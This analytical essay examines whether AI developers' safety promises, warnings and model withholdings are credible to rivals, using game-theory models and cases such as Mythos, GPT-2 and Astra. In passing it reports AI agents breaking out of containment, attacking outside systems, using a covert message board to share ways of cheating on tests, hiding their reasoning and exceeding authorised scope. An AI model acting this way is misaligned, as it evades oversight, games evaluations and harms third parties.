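A developer commits itself to little by calling for a joint pause while none is on offer. A company that planned to keep training in secret would want its competitors to pause without inspections, and would resist any arrangement that let others see its unreleased models. Support for strict checks on itself is therefore better evidence of a developer's intentions than support for slowing down. Axios calls the situation a classic prisoner's dilemma, but in a true prisoner's dilemma each company would cheat on any pause if it could get away with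 it. The signatories' claim that everyone would slow down together makes more sense if the situation is closer to a stag hunt, in which each company prefers to pause as long as the others do.

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia then signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, a voluntary agreement to set up internal controls, outside audits and oversight by independent board committees. Gan notes that it sets no penalties and no limit on development speed, so in his model each company gains as much from speeding up as before. Better safety work could even encourage companies to speed up. When he raises the share of computing power that every developer spends on safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 54%, but developers also raise their research share from 50% to 75%.

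### Moved goalposts or an honest promise?

The Institute's reviewers described the changes to pause commitments as "moving the goalposts" and thought the changes had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. Axios notes that several of the reviewers share the Institute's concerns about advanced AI, but people without that affiliation can make the same complaint. In the online discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter called the change from an unconditional to a conditional policy "massive" and argued that if Anthropic had always meant its commitment to depend on other companies, it could have written that in 2023.

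The defence is that competitors should prefer an honest narrow promise to a broad one that nobody expects a company to keep. Anthropic rewrote its commitment before any rival had forced it to choose between pausing and falling behind. If it had waited, it might have kept the old promise and then broken it, and its competitors would have planned around a pause that didn't happen. They now have a more accurate idea of what it will do.

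This defence depends on the premise that the old promise carried no weight. Holden Karnofsky has described pressure inside Anthropic to conclude that its models lacked dangerous capabilities, which suggests that staff expected a finding of such capabilities to have consequences. A promise can also influence a company that would rather not keep it, because breaking it in public is embarrassing. Anthropic avoided that embarrassment by changing the rule first, which also removed some of the pressure that might have made it pause.

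A promise to pause only while rivals are careful gives them a reason to stay careful, whereas an unconditional promise to pause lets a careless rival gain a lead without risk. In the model with two companies, the threat of ending the pause is what makes restraint possible. But that threat works only if it depends on what each rival does, and Anthropic's duty to delay until it matches its competitors arises only when all of them are careful. A company that adopts a better safeguard can expect Anthropic to make a significant effort to match it if the cost is similar, but it can't count on Anthropic to hold back a model while another competitor remains careless.

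Competitors also have to consider how long a promise will last. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer propose policy changes, and the board approves them after consulting the company's oversight trust. A spokesperson cited this procedure to Obsolete when disputing that Anthropic could update the policy at any time. But Anthropic commits only to publishing a new version on or before the day it takes effect, and it issued five versions between February and July 2026. Most of the later edits were small, and one strengthened outside review of its risk reports, but a rival that slowed down in reliance on the policy might not learn that a commitment had been dropped until the day it lapsed. The promise would be worth more to competitors if Anthropic gave several months' notice before weakening it, because they would have time to respond before the change took effect.

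## How have rivals responded to one another's safety claims?

Executives and researchers at AI companies often comment on competitors' safety claims, and many of the comments are scornful. These comments are the most direct evidence that rivals discount one another's claims, but a scornful comment can win customers even if the speaker doesn't believe it. Private remarks and changes in conduct are better evidence, though there is much less of either.

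### Accusations in public

Some critics think a competitor is careless, and others think it exaggerates the danger of its own technology. When xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report in July 2025, Anthropic safety researcher Samuel Marks called the omission "reckless" and a break from industry best practices (Fortune, 2025). Marks could see that the report was missing without knowing anything about xAI's internal work. His complaint also suggests that rivals give such reports some weight, since he would have had little reason to object if he thought them worthless.

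Several chief executives have accused rivals of exaggerating the dangers of AI. In April 2026 Sam Altman of OpenAI dismissed Anthropic's presentation of Mythos, a model it had kept from general release, as "fear-based marketing". Arthur Mensch, who runs the French developer Mistral, said in February that warnings of catastrophe from Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei were mostly distraction tactics and that the extreme risks were science fiction, according to *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη θα καθορίζει τον τρόπο που ψηφίζουμε* (2026), a report in the Greek newspaper Ta Nea. He was more worried about AI's influence on how people think and vote.

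By late September, AI agents at both American companies had broken into outside systems. Mensch also accused his competitors of carelessness, calling the American safety debate "a cover for the negligence of some of our competitors", IBTimes' *Mistral CEO Takes Aim at OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports. In October he blamed the incidents on poor design and supervision, and said that operators can still disconnect the systems, according to ABC Color's *Mistral AI alerta de riesgo de concentración en IA* (2026).

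The two accusations are consistent. If a model escapes because its developer secured it poorly, the escape is evidence of bad engineering more than of a dangerously independent machine. Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis* partly supports Mensch. Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had accidentally given their test agents internet access. But OpenAI's agents found their own way out of systems meant to contain them, and used a covert message board to share ways of cheating on tests. OpenAI may still have been negligent, but negligence wouldn't show that the agents were harmless.

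Uljan Sharka, who runs Domyn, the company the European Union chose to build an open-source frontier model, went further than Mensch. In an interview with VandeHei (2026), *Europe's $2B AI upstart says OpenAI, Anthropic are lying about safety*, he accused OpenAI and Anthropic of deliberately lying. Sharka believes that the technology has plateaued and that the companies train their "autonomous" agents to behave alarmingly. He thinks they want to raise their valuations before selling shares and buy time to build something that matches the hype. The companies replied that their fears come from private tests and from models Sharka has never seen. That may well be true, but he can't check it, and a company that was exaggerating would say the same.

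Some evidence against Sharka's theory doesn't depend on the executives. METR analysed the transcripts of OpenAI's agents and described the message board itself. The companies' staff also sound worried, sometimes against their own financial interest. Drake Thomas, who works on safety at Anthropic, wrote that he would "burn my equity to the ground in a heartbeat" for a 1% better chance of surviving. In November more than two dozen sources told Axios about unreleased models, some of which had hidden how they reached their answers, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. A 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers, which Fortune (2026) cites, found that the typical respondent saw a 5% chance of AI causing human extinction or something similarly severe. The companies' warnings could still be wrong, but their executives are unlikely to have made them up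 for a share sale in 2026.

Investors do not clearly reward alarming news either. According to IBTimes UK, Anthropic's shares fell below their initial offering price for the first time on the day Axios published its report, although other news could explain the fall.

Whatever their merits, the accusations are weak evidence of what Mensch and Sharka privately believe. Domyn sells AI systems that customers own and control, and Mistral presents itself as an alternative to the large American developers, so both gain if customers think those developers are dishonest. An executive would have the same commercial reason to ridicule Anthropic's warnings whether or not he believed them. Ridicule, like a claim to be careful, is therefore something a company can offer without being sincere. Mistral's failure to publish the safety framework it promised is also easier to defend if the dangers are science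 fiction. On the other hand, a company that is behind ought to welcome a pause by the leaders, provided it doesn't have to pause too.

A rival's dismissal deserves more attention when others can test it. Mensch told a French commission of inquiry that Mistral's own models, or Chinese ones, could find the same security flaws as Mythos, according to The Decoder's *Mistral CEO Arthur Mensch warns France*. Mistral could test this by running its models on the same software and publishing the results. Mensch used the claim to argue that France shouldn't let Mythos scan its army's code, because the army would come to depend on it. The EU was meanwhile negotiating with Anthropic and OpenAI for early access to their strongest cybersecurity models, so some European officials apparently took the claims about them seriously.

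### What rivals think in private

The best evidence of a developer's private opinion of a rival is a memo that Amodei sent to his staff in early 2026. The Pentagon had just broken with Anthropic over Anthropic's two limits on military use. Hours after the break, OpenAI made its own deal, accepting the Pentagon's wording, "any lawful use", and said its contract made clear that domestic surveillance was unlawful.

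In a memo leaked to The Information, Amodei called OpenAI's approach "safety theater" and Altman's public statements "straight up lies", according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff 'gullible'*. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"* gives the fuller phrase, "80% safety theater". If that phrase fairly summarizes his view, he discounted OpenAI's safeguards heavily but not completely.

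Amodei was unusually well placed to judge OpenAI's deal because he had just negotiated with the same customer and rejected the same wording. OpenAI soon admitted that the deal had looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and reopened it, so his suspicion had some basis. But he wrote the memo within hours of losing the contract, and it is a poor guide to how developers judge one another's testing or security, about which he would know much less.

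He later apologised for the tone and said the memo didn't reflect his "careful or considered views". It is hard to know which version to believe, because he wrote the memo in anger and apologised while Anthropic's investors were pushing for a truce. Even the memo wasn't really private, since it went to more than 2,000 employees and he had to expect a leak. Lawsuits may eventually provide better evidence, because courts can make companies hand over messages between a few colleagues.

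Hindustan Times reported that when OpenAI admitted in July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, researchers at Anthropic at first privately took the incident as proof that their own company's approach was safer. Before the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its own test agents had attacked outside companies. A developer may therefore underestimate its rivals' caution partly because it overestimates its own.

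### What rivals did

Altman matched Amodei's September promise on outside evaluators the day Amodei made it. This is weak evidence that he trusted Anthropic, because he couldn't yet have seen whether it would keep its word. He would have had much the same reason to match the promise if he had thought it was empty, since OpenAI would have looked less careful than its competitor if it had stayed silent. A promise that depended on Anthropic actually letting evaluators in would have been better evidence of what he believed.

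Elon Musk, who runs xAI, replied "Dario is right" without proposing any policy. Outlook India notes that xAI had raised $20 billion to speed up its work. Hindustan Times counts Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among the four leaders who agreed that day on the need to slow down, but Outlook India reports that Google DeepMind wasn't endorsing a slowdown. Both could be true if Hassabis was speaking for himself. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that in July he had proposed an industry-funded, federally overseen standards body that would test models before release. His plan might slow development, but it doesn't require a slowdown.

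Agreeing with a rival's warning is almost as easy as mocking it, and can make an executive appear responsible without committing the company to anything in particular. Private discussions are slightly better evidence of sincerity because they have a smaller audience. OpenAI's head of global policy, Chris Lehane, said in September that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks (Yildirim, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*, 2026). OpenAI representatives also told reporters that they had talked with both companies about pausing development (Associated Press, *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety*, 2026). But OpenAI chose to publicise the talks, and it has released few details of what anyone offered.

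At least once, OpenAI has copied a competitor's safeguard. A few days after signing its Pentagon deal, it began working to add an explicit ban on using its AI for the domestic surveillance of Americans, one of the two limits Anthropic had insisted on, according to Nolan (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*. OpenAI was under pressure from the public and probably from its own staff, many of whom had signed open letters supporting Anthropic's position. It could see that the limit was popular without trusting Anthropic in general. Still, rivals could not dismiss this particular claim as empty, because Anthropic had given up a contract for it.

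OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps to pause training in 2026. Fortune attributes this partly to growing alarm among researchers, who had seen incidents at their own companies. They would hardly have needed a competitor's assurances to persuade them, so the pauses are weak evidence of whether either company believed the other.

OpenAI reacted differently to a rumour about Anthropic's capabilities, acting on it even though a rumour is worse evidence than a safety report. Hindustan Times reports that after OpenAI's researchers saw claims online that Anthropic had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, which are famous open questions in mathematics, they set their own latest model to work on one of the problems.

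OpenAI may have been no surer of this rumour than of Anthropic's safety claims. Suppose a developer loses 1 point by following up a rumour and 20 by ignoring a true one, because its rival gets ahead. (The figures are invented.) It should then follow up any rumour with more than a 5% chance of being true. In the earlier stag hunt, a developer needed to be two thirds sure of its rival's caution before being careful itself. A developer that was 50% sure of both would follow up the rumour but not act on the safety claim. So a developer that carries on unchanged after a rival publishes a safety report may have believed much of the report, but not enough to risk slowing down.

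### A race in which players could see each other's choices

An experiment can rule out some of these explanations because everyone knows the payoffs. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online to play companies racing to develop a technology, and 340 of them finished. In each round, paired players each chose Safe or Unsafe. Safe moved a player forward one step, while Unsafe moved them one and a half steps and earned them more money that round. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one.

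The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. A winner who had played Unsafe in every round faced the maximum risk of losing all earnings from the game, and one who had played it in half the rounds faced half that risk. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

| Maximum risk | Share of choices that were Unsafe | Average earnings if both always play Unsafe | Average earnings if both always play Safe |
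|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 61 | 59 |
| 60% | 56% | 27 | 59 |
| 90% | 56% | 7 | 59 |

The last two columns are calculated for nine rounds, the expected length of a game. At a 90% risk, two players who always chose Unsafe would keep about 7 units each instead of 59, yet players chose Unsafe more than half the time. The prize explains part of this. Against an opponent who plays Safe no matter what, one Unsafe round out of nine is enough to win all 100 units, with only a 10% risk of losing everything.

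Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would be safer at a 90% risk than at 60%, and that players' general appetite for risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. In an unplanned analysis, the best predictor of an Unsafe choice was whether the opponent had just played Unsafe, which roughly doubled the odds. In another regression, closer to the planned one, the opponent's Unsafe move raised the odds by only about a third, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057).

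The evidence for the effect in the title is weaker. Players who were behind tended to choose Unsafe more often, but the statistical significance of this depended on whether the analysis included each player's first choice. Fernández Domingos and Han also warn that the results don't show that one player's choice caused the other's, since each choice depends on everything that happened earlier in the game.

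The players couldn't send each other messages, so the experiment can't show whether people discount what a rival says about its own caution. It does suggest that people pay attention to what a rival does when they can see it. After every round, players saw the opponent's choice, progress and accumulated risk. An AI developer sees its rivals' progress when they release models, but rarely sees the choices behind it, and fast progress may come from good research or skipped tests. To test discounting directly, an experimenter would have to hide the choices and let the players describe them.

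### Why rivals distrust warnings too

A developer's warning that AI in general is becoming dangerous is less believable than an admission of a flaw in its own model, because the warning isn't really bad news for the developer. It implies that the developer's own models are powerful, and it may slow down any competitor that believes it.

*A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, examines what happens when this suspicion is common. Two competing labs each have a private early warning system, meaning tests designed to detect a serious danger before it causes harm. Each lab has to decide whether to start a costly safety project, and whether to show its rival the evidence. The model produces two results:

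- Labs can fall into a "hysteresis trap", in which they set the level of risk at which they would act too high because they are afraid of losing their place in the race. Even compelling warnings then fail to produce joint action.
- A lab that discloses selectively, to make a danger look more severe, can destroy trust in shared evidence. A warning is most credible when rivals are close to being able to verify the evidence themselves.

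The following invented example, which is not from the paper, shows how the two problems can combine. Two developers, A and B, use the same new training method. Both think there is a 10% chance that it produces models that deceive their testers. If it does, a disaster will follow, and each developer will lose 20 units of value unless it has completed a safety project, which uses 5 units. A developer that does the project alone also loses ground worth another 5. The project is therefore worth doing at a risk above 25% if the rival does it too, but only above 50% if the rival doesn't.

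1. A runs a test that raises an alarm half the time if the method is dangerous and a tenth of the time if it is harmless. It raises an alarm, and by Bayes' rule A's estimate of the danger goes from 10% to 36%.
2. At 36%, A would start the project if B did, but not alone. It shows B the result, hoping to persuade it.
3. B doesn't know how many tests A ran. Anyone who runs ten such tests on a harmless method will get at least one alarm 65% of the time. If B suspects that A ran ten and disclosed only an alarming one, its own estimate rises to just 15%.
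4. B does nothing, so A does nothing either.

A was honest, and both developers would have gained from acting on its evidence. Publishing every test result would help A only if B could be sure the list was complete. If B could run the test itself and it raised an alarm again, B's estimate would reach at least 36% without B having to trust A.

The example also shows hysteresis, which means that a system's state depends on its history as well as on present conditions. A 36% risk would be enough to keep A and B working on their safety projects if both had already started, but neither has, and the same risk is not enough to make them start.

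The events of September 2026 fit this account fairly well. Amodei's essay cited the Hugging Face attack and less serious incidents at other companies, including Anthropic. Altman didn't have to rely on Amodei's word about the danger, since OpenAI's own agents had carried out the attack. Sharka hadn't seen the private tests, and he called the warnings a lie. But commercial interests could explain the same pattern. OpenAI and Anthropic were the leaders, and a joint slowdown would have let each ease off without losing ground to the other.

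### When a believed warning speeds up the race

A developer may not slow down even if it believes a warning, especially if it still doubts its rival's caution. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that a "warning shot" (a limited disaster that alerts everyone to the danger) probably wouldn't make competitors cooperate, contrary to a common prediction, because the winner would still take nearly everything. A warning shot would even speed up developers that think they are safer than their rivals.

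Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance of catastrophe if it wins the race and a 20% chance if its rival does, and that a catastrophe would mean a loss of 100. Winning reduces its expected loss by 10, apart from any profit. If a warning shot then convinces it that the loss would be 300, winning reduces its expected loss by 30, so it has more reason to hurry. If it had thought its rival was just as safe, the warning shot would not have made winning more valuable.

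Two rival developers may each believe that they are the safer one and should therefore race. At least one of them must be wrong, but both will race. Anthropic's researchers reasoned this way when they first took the Hugging Face attack as proof that their own approach was safer. According to *Strategic Preemption*, a warning shot would slow the race only if it led to changes in developers' incentives, such as liability for the harm they cause.

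In another race model, the outcome depends on how much the firms trust each other at the start. Import AI (2026), the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, summarises the model, which seems to come from a separate paper by Fudenberg and Koh. Two firms watch each other's progress, and either can stop for good. Trust here means how likely each firm thinks the other is to be rational. If trust is low, the firms always race until disaster strikes. If it is intermediate, they may stop at once or race to disaster, depending on what each expects of the other. If it is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race for ever, and each doubling of the odds that a rival is rational cuts that chance to roughly a quarter of its previous value.

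Low and intermediate trust could be hard to tell apart from outside, because in both cases the firms may race and may have commercial reasons to insult each other. But a believable safety report would matter far more when trust is intermediate, because a change in expectations could then be enough to make both firms stop racing.

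## Does holding back a model show that its developer is careful?

Miles Brundage argues in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment* that developers would cut fewer corners if they knew their competitors were being careful too. They can seldom learn this from what competitors say. But a competitor can also do something expensive, such as finishing a model and then not selling it, or selling it only to a few customers. Economists call such an act a costly signal if a careful developer would find it worth the expense and a careless one would not.

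### What a sacrifice has to cost

In the earlier stag hunt, the listener puts the chance that its rival is careful at 1/2, and will be careful itself only if that chance is above 2/3. Suppose a careful rival stays careful only if the listener is careful too. This rival gets 4 if the listener believes it is careful, because both are then careful, and 2 if not, because both are then careless. It therefore gains 2 from being believed. (In the earlier example it gained 4, because the careful type stayed careful regardless.) A careless rival gets 3 if the listener believes it is careful and 2 if not, so it gains only 1. Before either side decides how careful to be, the rival can delay a launch, and the listener can see how much it gives up by doing so.

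| Cost of the delay | Does a careless rival delay? | Does a careful rival delay? | Listener's estimate after a delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Yes | Yes | Still 1/2 |
| Between 1 and 2 | No | Yes | Close to 1 |
| Above 2 | No | No | No one delays in order to be believed |

If delaying costs 1.5, a careful rival that delays ends up with 2.5 and a careless one with 1.5. Either would get 2 by launching on time, so only the careful rival gains by delaying.

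The economist Michael Spence made this kind of argument about education in 1973. In his example, employers can't see ability, and pay 2 to workers they think are able and 1 to the rest. A unit of education costs an able worker 0.5 and a less able one 1. If employers pay the higher wage only to people with, say, 1.5 units, only able workers will get them, even if the courses teach nothing useful. Spence's workers differ in what the signal costs them, whereas the developers above face the same cost and differ in what they gain from being believed.

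What matters is the net cost of a delay, after subtracting everything it brings in. Suppose a delay appears to cost 1.5 in lost sales. If the company lacked the computing capacity to serve many customers, the true loss might be 0.3. If instead headlines about a model too dangerous to sell attract customers and investors worth 0.8, the net cost is 0.7. Even a careless developer would delay in either case.

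A rival usually has to guess the net cost. Let *h* be the probability it gives to the delay having really cost between 1 and 2, and assume that otherwise it cost less than 1. Careful developers delay in both cases and careless ones only when it is cheap, so the probability that a developer that delays is careful is

1 / (1 + (1 − *h*)) = 1 / (2 − *h*)

This is above 2/3 only when *h* is above 1/2, so the rival should be persuaded only if it thinks the sacrifice was more likely real than not.

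Even a real sacrifice can fail to show that a developer is careful if a careless one could win much more later. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They worry that an aggressive state would make the sacrifices needed to look restrained, then stop pretending once it was strong enough. In the developers' game, a careless company might value a rival's restraint at 5 instead of 3 because it expected to take the whole market. Being believed would then be worth 3 to it and only 2 to a careful company, so no sacrifice could distinguish the two. Patell and Guest also point out that intentions change, because the people in charge and their aims change. A company's decision to delay a launch in 2022 is therefore weak evidence about that company in 2026.

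### Four ways to pay

Political scientists have adapted these ideas to threats and promises between states. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways for leaders to be believed. They can tie their hands, by making a public commitment that voters will punish them for breaking, or sink costs, by doing something expensive up front, such as mobilising troops. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either signal, and on average they do better by tying their hands, though this makes war more likely. Fearon notes that real leaders sometimes bluff and that his model doesn't explain why.

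Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020) adds two more mechanisms, based on when the sender bears the cost and whether that cost depends on what the sender does afterwards. *Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applies all four to AI.

| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Does the cost depend on later conduct? | CSET's example |
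|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, the sender pays only if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test models |
| Sunk costs | At once | No | Building large testing facilities |
| Instalment costs | Later | No | Continuing checks on AI systems |
| Reducible costs | At once | Yes, the sender can recover the cost by keeping its word | Investing in models that are easier to interpret |

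CSET defines a costly signal as one whose sender loses something if it backs down. Strictly, this describes only tying hands. Building an expensive testing centre shows that a developer was willing to spend the money, but the money is gone whether or not the developer acts on the test results. Reducible costs give a better incentive. For example, a developer might deposit money with a third party and get it back only if it kept its safeguards in place for a year.

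Quek also tested how much credibility each mechanism adds. Sunk, instalment and tied-hands costs raised credibility a lot when they were high but had no effect when they were low, much as any cost below 1 changes nothing in the calculation above. Only reducible costs raised credibility even when they were low.

Withholding a finished model is mostly an instalment cost. The developer loses another month's sales each month and can stop the losses at any time by launching. Brundage observes that a decisive signal may require giving up flexibility, and a developer that withholds a model gives up very little. If each month costs 0.25, a careless developer could afford to imitate a careful one for up to four months, at a total cost of 1, while a careful one could hold out for eight. If a rival could be persuaded before four months had passed, careless developers would have a reason to imitate careful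 ones, so the rival should learn almost nothing from the announcement itself. By the fifth month, the rival may already have launched a model of its own.

A developer that holds back a model out of caution also has to stay in business during the delay. Rosenstock warns that expensive signals may be "incompatible with competitive success", in which case the companies that send them will tend to disappear.

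### GPT-2 and the first Claude

When a developer holds back a model, a rival should ask what the developer gave up, whether a careless developer would have done the same, and what else could explain the decision.

In February 2019 OpenAI announced that it considered its new language model, GPT-2, too dangerous to release in full, and it released the model in stages over the rest of the year. OpenAI gave up very little money by waiting, because it didn't sell access to its models until 2020, and it received a great deal of attention. Its stated reason was the risk of misuse, and it may well have been sincere, but a careless developer could have held the model back just for the attention. The delay also didn't prevent two graduate students from publishing a replica of the full model that August, before OpenAI had released its own.

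Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, made the public case for holding GPT-2 back, according to *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical piece in the newsletter Tech Trenches. Dario Amodei led the research team that built the model. Both later co-founded Anthropic, which withheld a model seven years after GPT-2. Their concern is probably sincere, since they have held it for seven years, but they also know from experience how much attention a withheld model gets.

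Anthropic's first such decision got much less attention. By its own account, it trained the first version of its chatbot Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, and Claude followed in March 2023. CSET's brief presented the delay as an example of credible signalling. It argued that by waiting until another company had a similar product, Anthropic had shown that it wanted to avoid "exactly the kind of frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to have set off (quoted in The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*). CSET classed the lost revenue as an instalment cost because Anthropic could not earn it back later.

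Hardly anyone expected ChatGPT to be such a success, so when Anthropic held back its own chatbot, it probably thought it was giving up much less than the chance to launch the first hugely popular one. That weakens the signal, which depends on what the sender expected to lose. A careless company with a good chatbot would probably have launched it, which counts in Anthropic's favour. But Anthropic was about a year old, had no customers and may have lacked the capacity to serve millions of people. The delay also got little publicity, which makes a marketing motive unlikely but means that most competitors learned of the sacrifice only when it was over, too late to respond with restraint.

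CSET's interpretation caused more trouble than the delay itself. Helen Toner, who co-wrote the brief, sat on OpenAI's board. In an email that Futurism quotes from The New York Times, Altman wrote that he had reprimanded her for the paper because "any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight". The US Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI at the time. Toner says Altman then lied to other board members to try to force her out, as Hetzner (2024) reports in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*. The Decoder, citing The New Yorker, reports that Altman described his approach as "ham-fisted" but denied being manipulative. The board dismissed him in November 2023, and he returned within days.

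In the email, at least, Altman objected that the paper could damage OpenAI, so we can't tell from it whether he thought CSET was right about Anthropic. He evidently believed regulators might take such a comparison seriously. Toner's praise of a competitor is more believable than most because as a director of OpenAI she had no obvious reason to flatter Anthropic.

She also said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes, which made it "basically impossible" to know how well they worked. ITPro's *Former OpenAI exec claims 'toxic atmosphere' and 'outright lying' prompted Altman coup* reports that OpenAI rejected her account, pointing to a later review of the board's reasons for dismissing him. If she is right, even a company's own directors can struggle to judge its internal practices, and a competitor that can see only a release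 date has far less information.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it didn't plan to release to the public, according to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*. Anthropic attributed the decision to the model's "large increase in capabilities", above all in finding and exploiting security flaws. It gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model* describes this as the first time since GPT-2 that a major developer had deemed a model too dangerous for the public.

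Anthropic held its best model back from general sale for about two months. In June it launched Claude Fable 5, a strictly limited version for general use, and Mythos 5, a more powerful version for vetted partners. It had said from the start that it eventually wanted users to be able to deploy models of this class at scale, so it only postponed most of the revenue. It still earned some in the meantime from partners, who paid $25 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $125 per million of output, according to *Claude Mythos Preview* on Claude Fast, a blog about Anthropic's products. Prices that high suggest the model was expensive to run, and Anthropic might have had trouble serving it to everyone.

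*Behold Mythos!*, a newsletter article on the June launch, describes months of headlines that "teased" a model with extraordinary abilities. Altman called the publicity fear-based marketing, but quite a lot of evidence from outside Anthropic suggests that the danger was also real. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated multi-step network intrusion from start to finish. Mozilla used it to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June.

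Some independent commentators agreed with the decision. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* that the restriction sounded necessary. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* accepted that the cautious rollout was justified. Scientific American found security experts who agreed that the model mattered but doubted the most alarming claims.

A rival can't easily judge Anthropic's character from its decision to restrict Mythos. If the danger was obvious, even a careless company might have restricted the model to avoid lawsuits and angering governments. If the danger was exaggerated, the restriction looks more like advertising. Withholding a model is the best evidence of caution when the danger is real but falls mainly on other people, few of whom would know whom to blame. Mythos partly fit this description, since most victims of a cyberattack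 never learn which model the attacker used.

There is also a safety argument for giving defenders early access. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, model a laboratory that decides when to give software defenders and attackers access to an AI model. A defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it. An attacker has to find the flaw and write an exploit, and can find the flaw by comparing the patched program with the old one. Releasing the model to both sides at once speeds up both, but the defender still has more steps to complete. Withholding it from everyone helps neither side, so only early access gives defenders a head start.

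A complete embargo would therefore look like a greater sacrifice than early access but do less good. Landolt and colleagues find that early access is the laboratory's best choice across the range of capabilities they consider plausible, though their capability estimates came from a panel of language models. They also assume the laboratory counts the defenders' welfare as its own, so their result can't show what a careless laboratory would do.

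To extend this argument with invented numbers, suppose that a period of early access spares defenders a loss of 10 and costs the laboratory 2. The laboratory will choose early access if it gives other people's losses more than 20% of the weight it gives its own, so a rival that sees early access can conclude that the laboratory cares at least that much. But if partner fees and publicity cut the net cost to 0.5, a weight of just over 5% is enough. If they are worth more than the original cost of 2, a laboratory that cares about nobody else will also choose early access.

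Anthropic probably did bear a net cost in lost sales, and this case is stronger than GPT-2's because Anthropic had a large business to lose. Its rivals still can't tell whether that cost was higher than a careless company would have paid.

### OpenAI's Astra models and Meta's Muse

In September 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity. Axios reported that month in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that OpenAI would give the full cyber capabilities only to a small group of testers. The version it sold to everyone else refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI gave up some business from security companies but kept the rest of the market, so the restriction probably cost it much less than withholding the whole model would have.

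A careless company would very likely have restricted Astra too. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face only two months earlier, and another attack, this time by customers using an unrestricted Astra, could have brought lawsuits and new laws. OpenAI had also promised in its Preparedness Framework to have safeguards in place for a model at this level, so the restriction has some value as a kept promise but was less of a voluntary sacrifice.

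Later the same month, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had not reliably stayed within the scope OpenAI had authorised in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI gave up more here, since the public release of a flagship model was only weeks away. The news also came out through a newspaper, so OpenAI may not have wanted publicity.

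But a model that exceeds its authority is a bad product as well as a dangerous one. Companies that let an agent work on their computers would notice the fault and complain, so even a developer that cared only about sales might have held the model back. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, even though it leaves out known obstacles more often than GPT-6 Astra did. A rival could learn something from which faults OpenAI accepts in a released model and which it does not, but only if OpenAI also published the test results for GPT-6.1 Astra.

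Meta's delay is the weakest evidence of care. In mid-September its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He was arguing that the industry didn't need to slow down together, and an example of a company restraining itself supported that argument. Software launches slip for many reasons, and only Meta knows whether Muse would have been ready on the original date. A careless company with a late product would also have good reason to describe the delay as caution, and it could do so without giving anything up.

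### Restrictions that are no sacrifice

Some models become unavailable because a government intervenes. After Anthropic released Fable 5, users apparently found ways around its safeguards, according to Stratechery, and a clash with the US government followed. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 under a government order. Export controls also made Mythos 5 unavailable, and Anthropic apologised to customers for the disruption. It restored access for a set of US organisations after the government approved, according to a notice in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

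A careful company and a careless one would both have obeyed the order, so the suspension gives rivals no reason to change their view of Anthropic. A company's behavior before and after an order might reveal something, for instance if it had warned the government about the weakness itself or asked for a longer restriction. Wanting to restore a product quickly doesn't show that a company is careless, since a careful one might think its safeguards were good enough.

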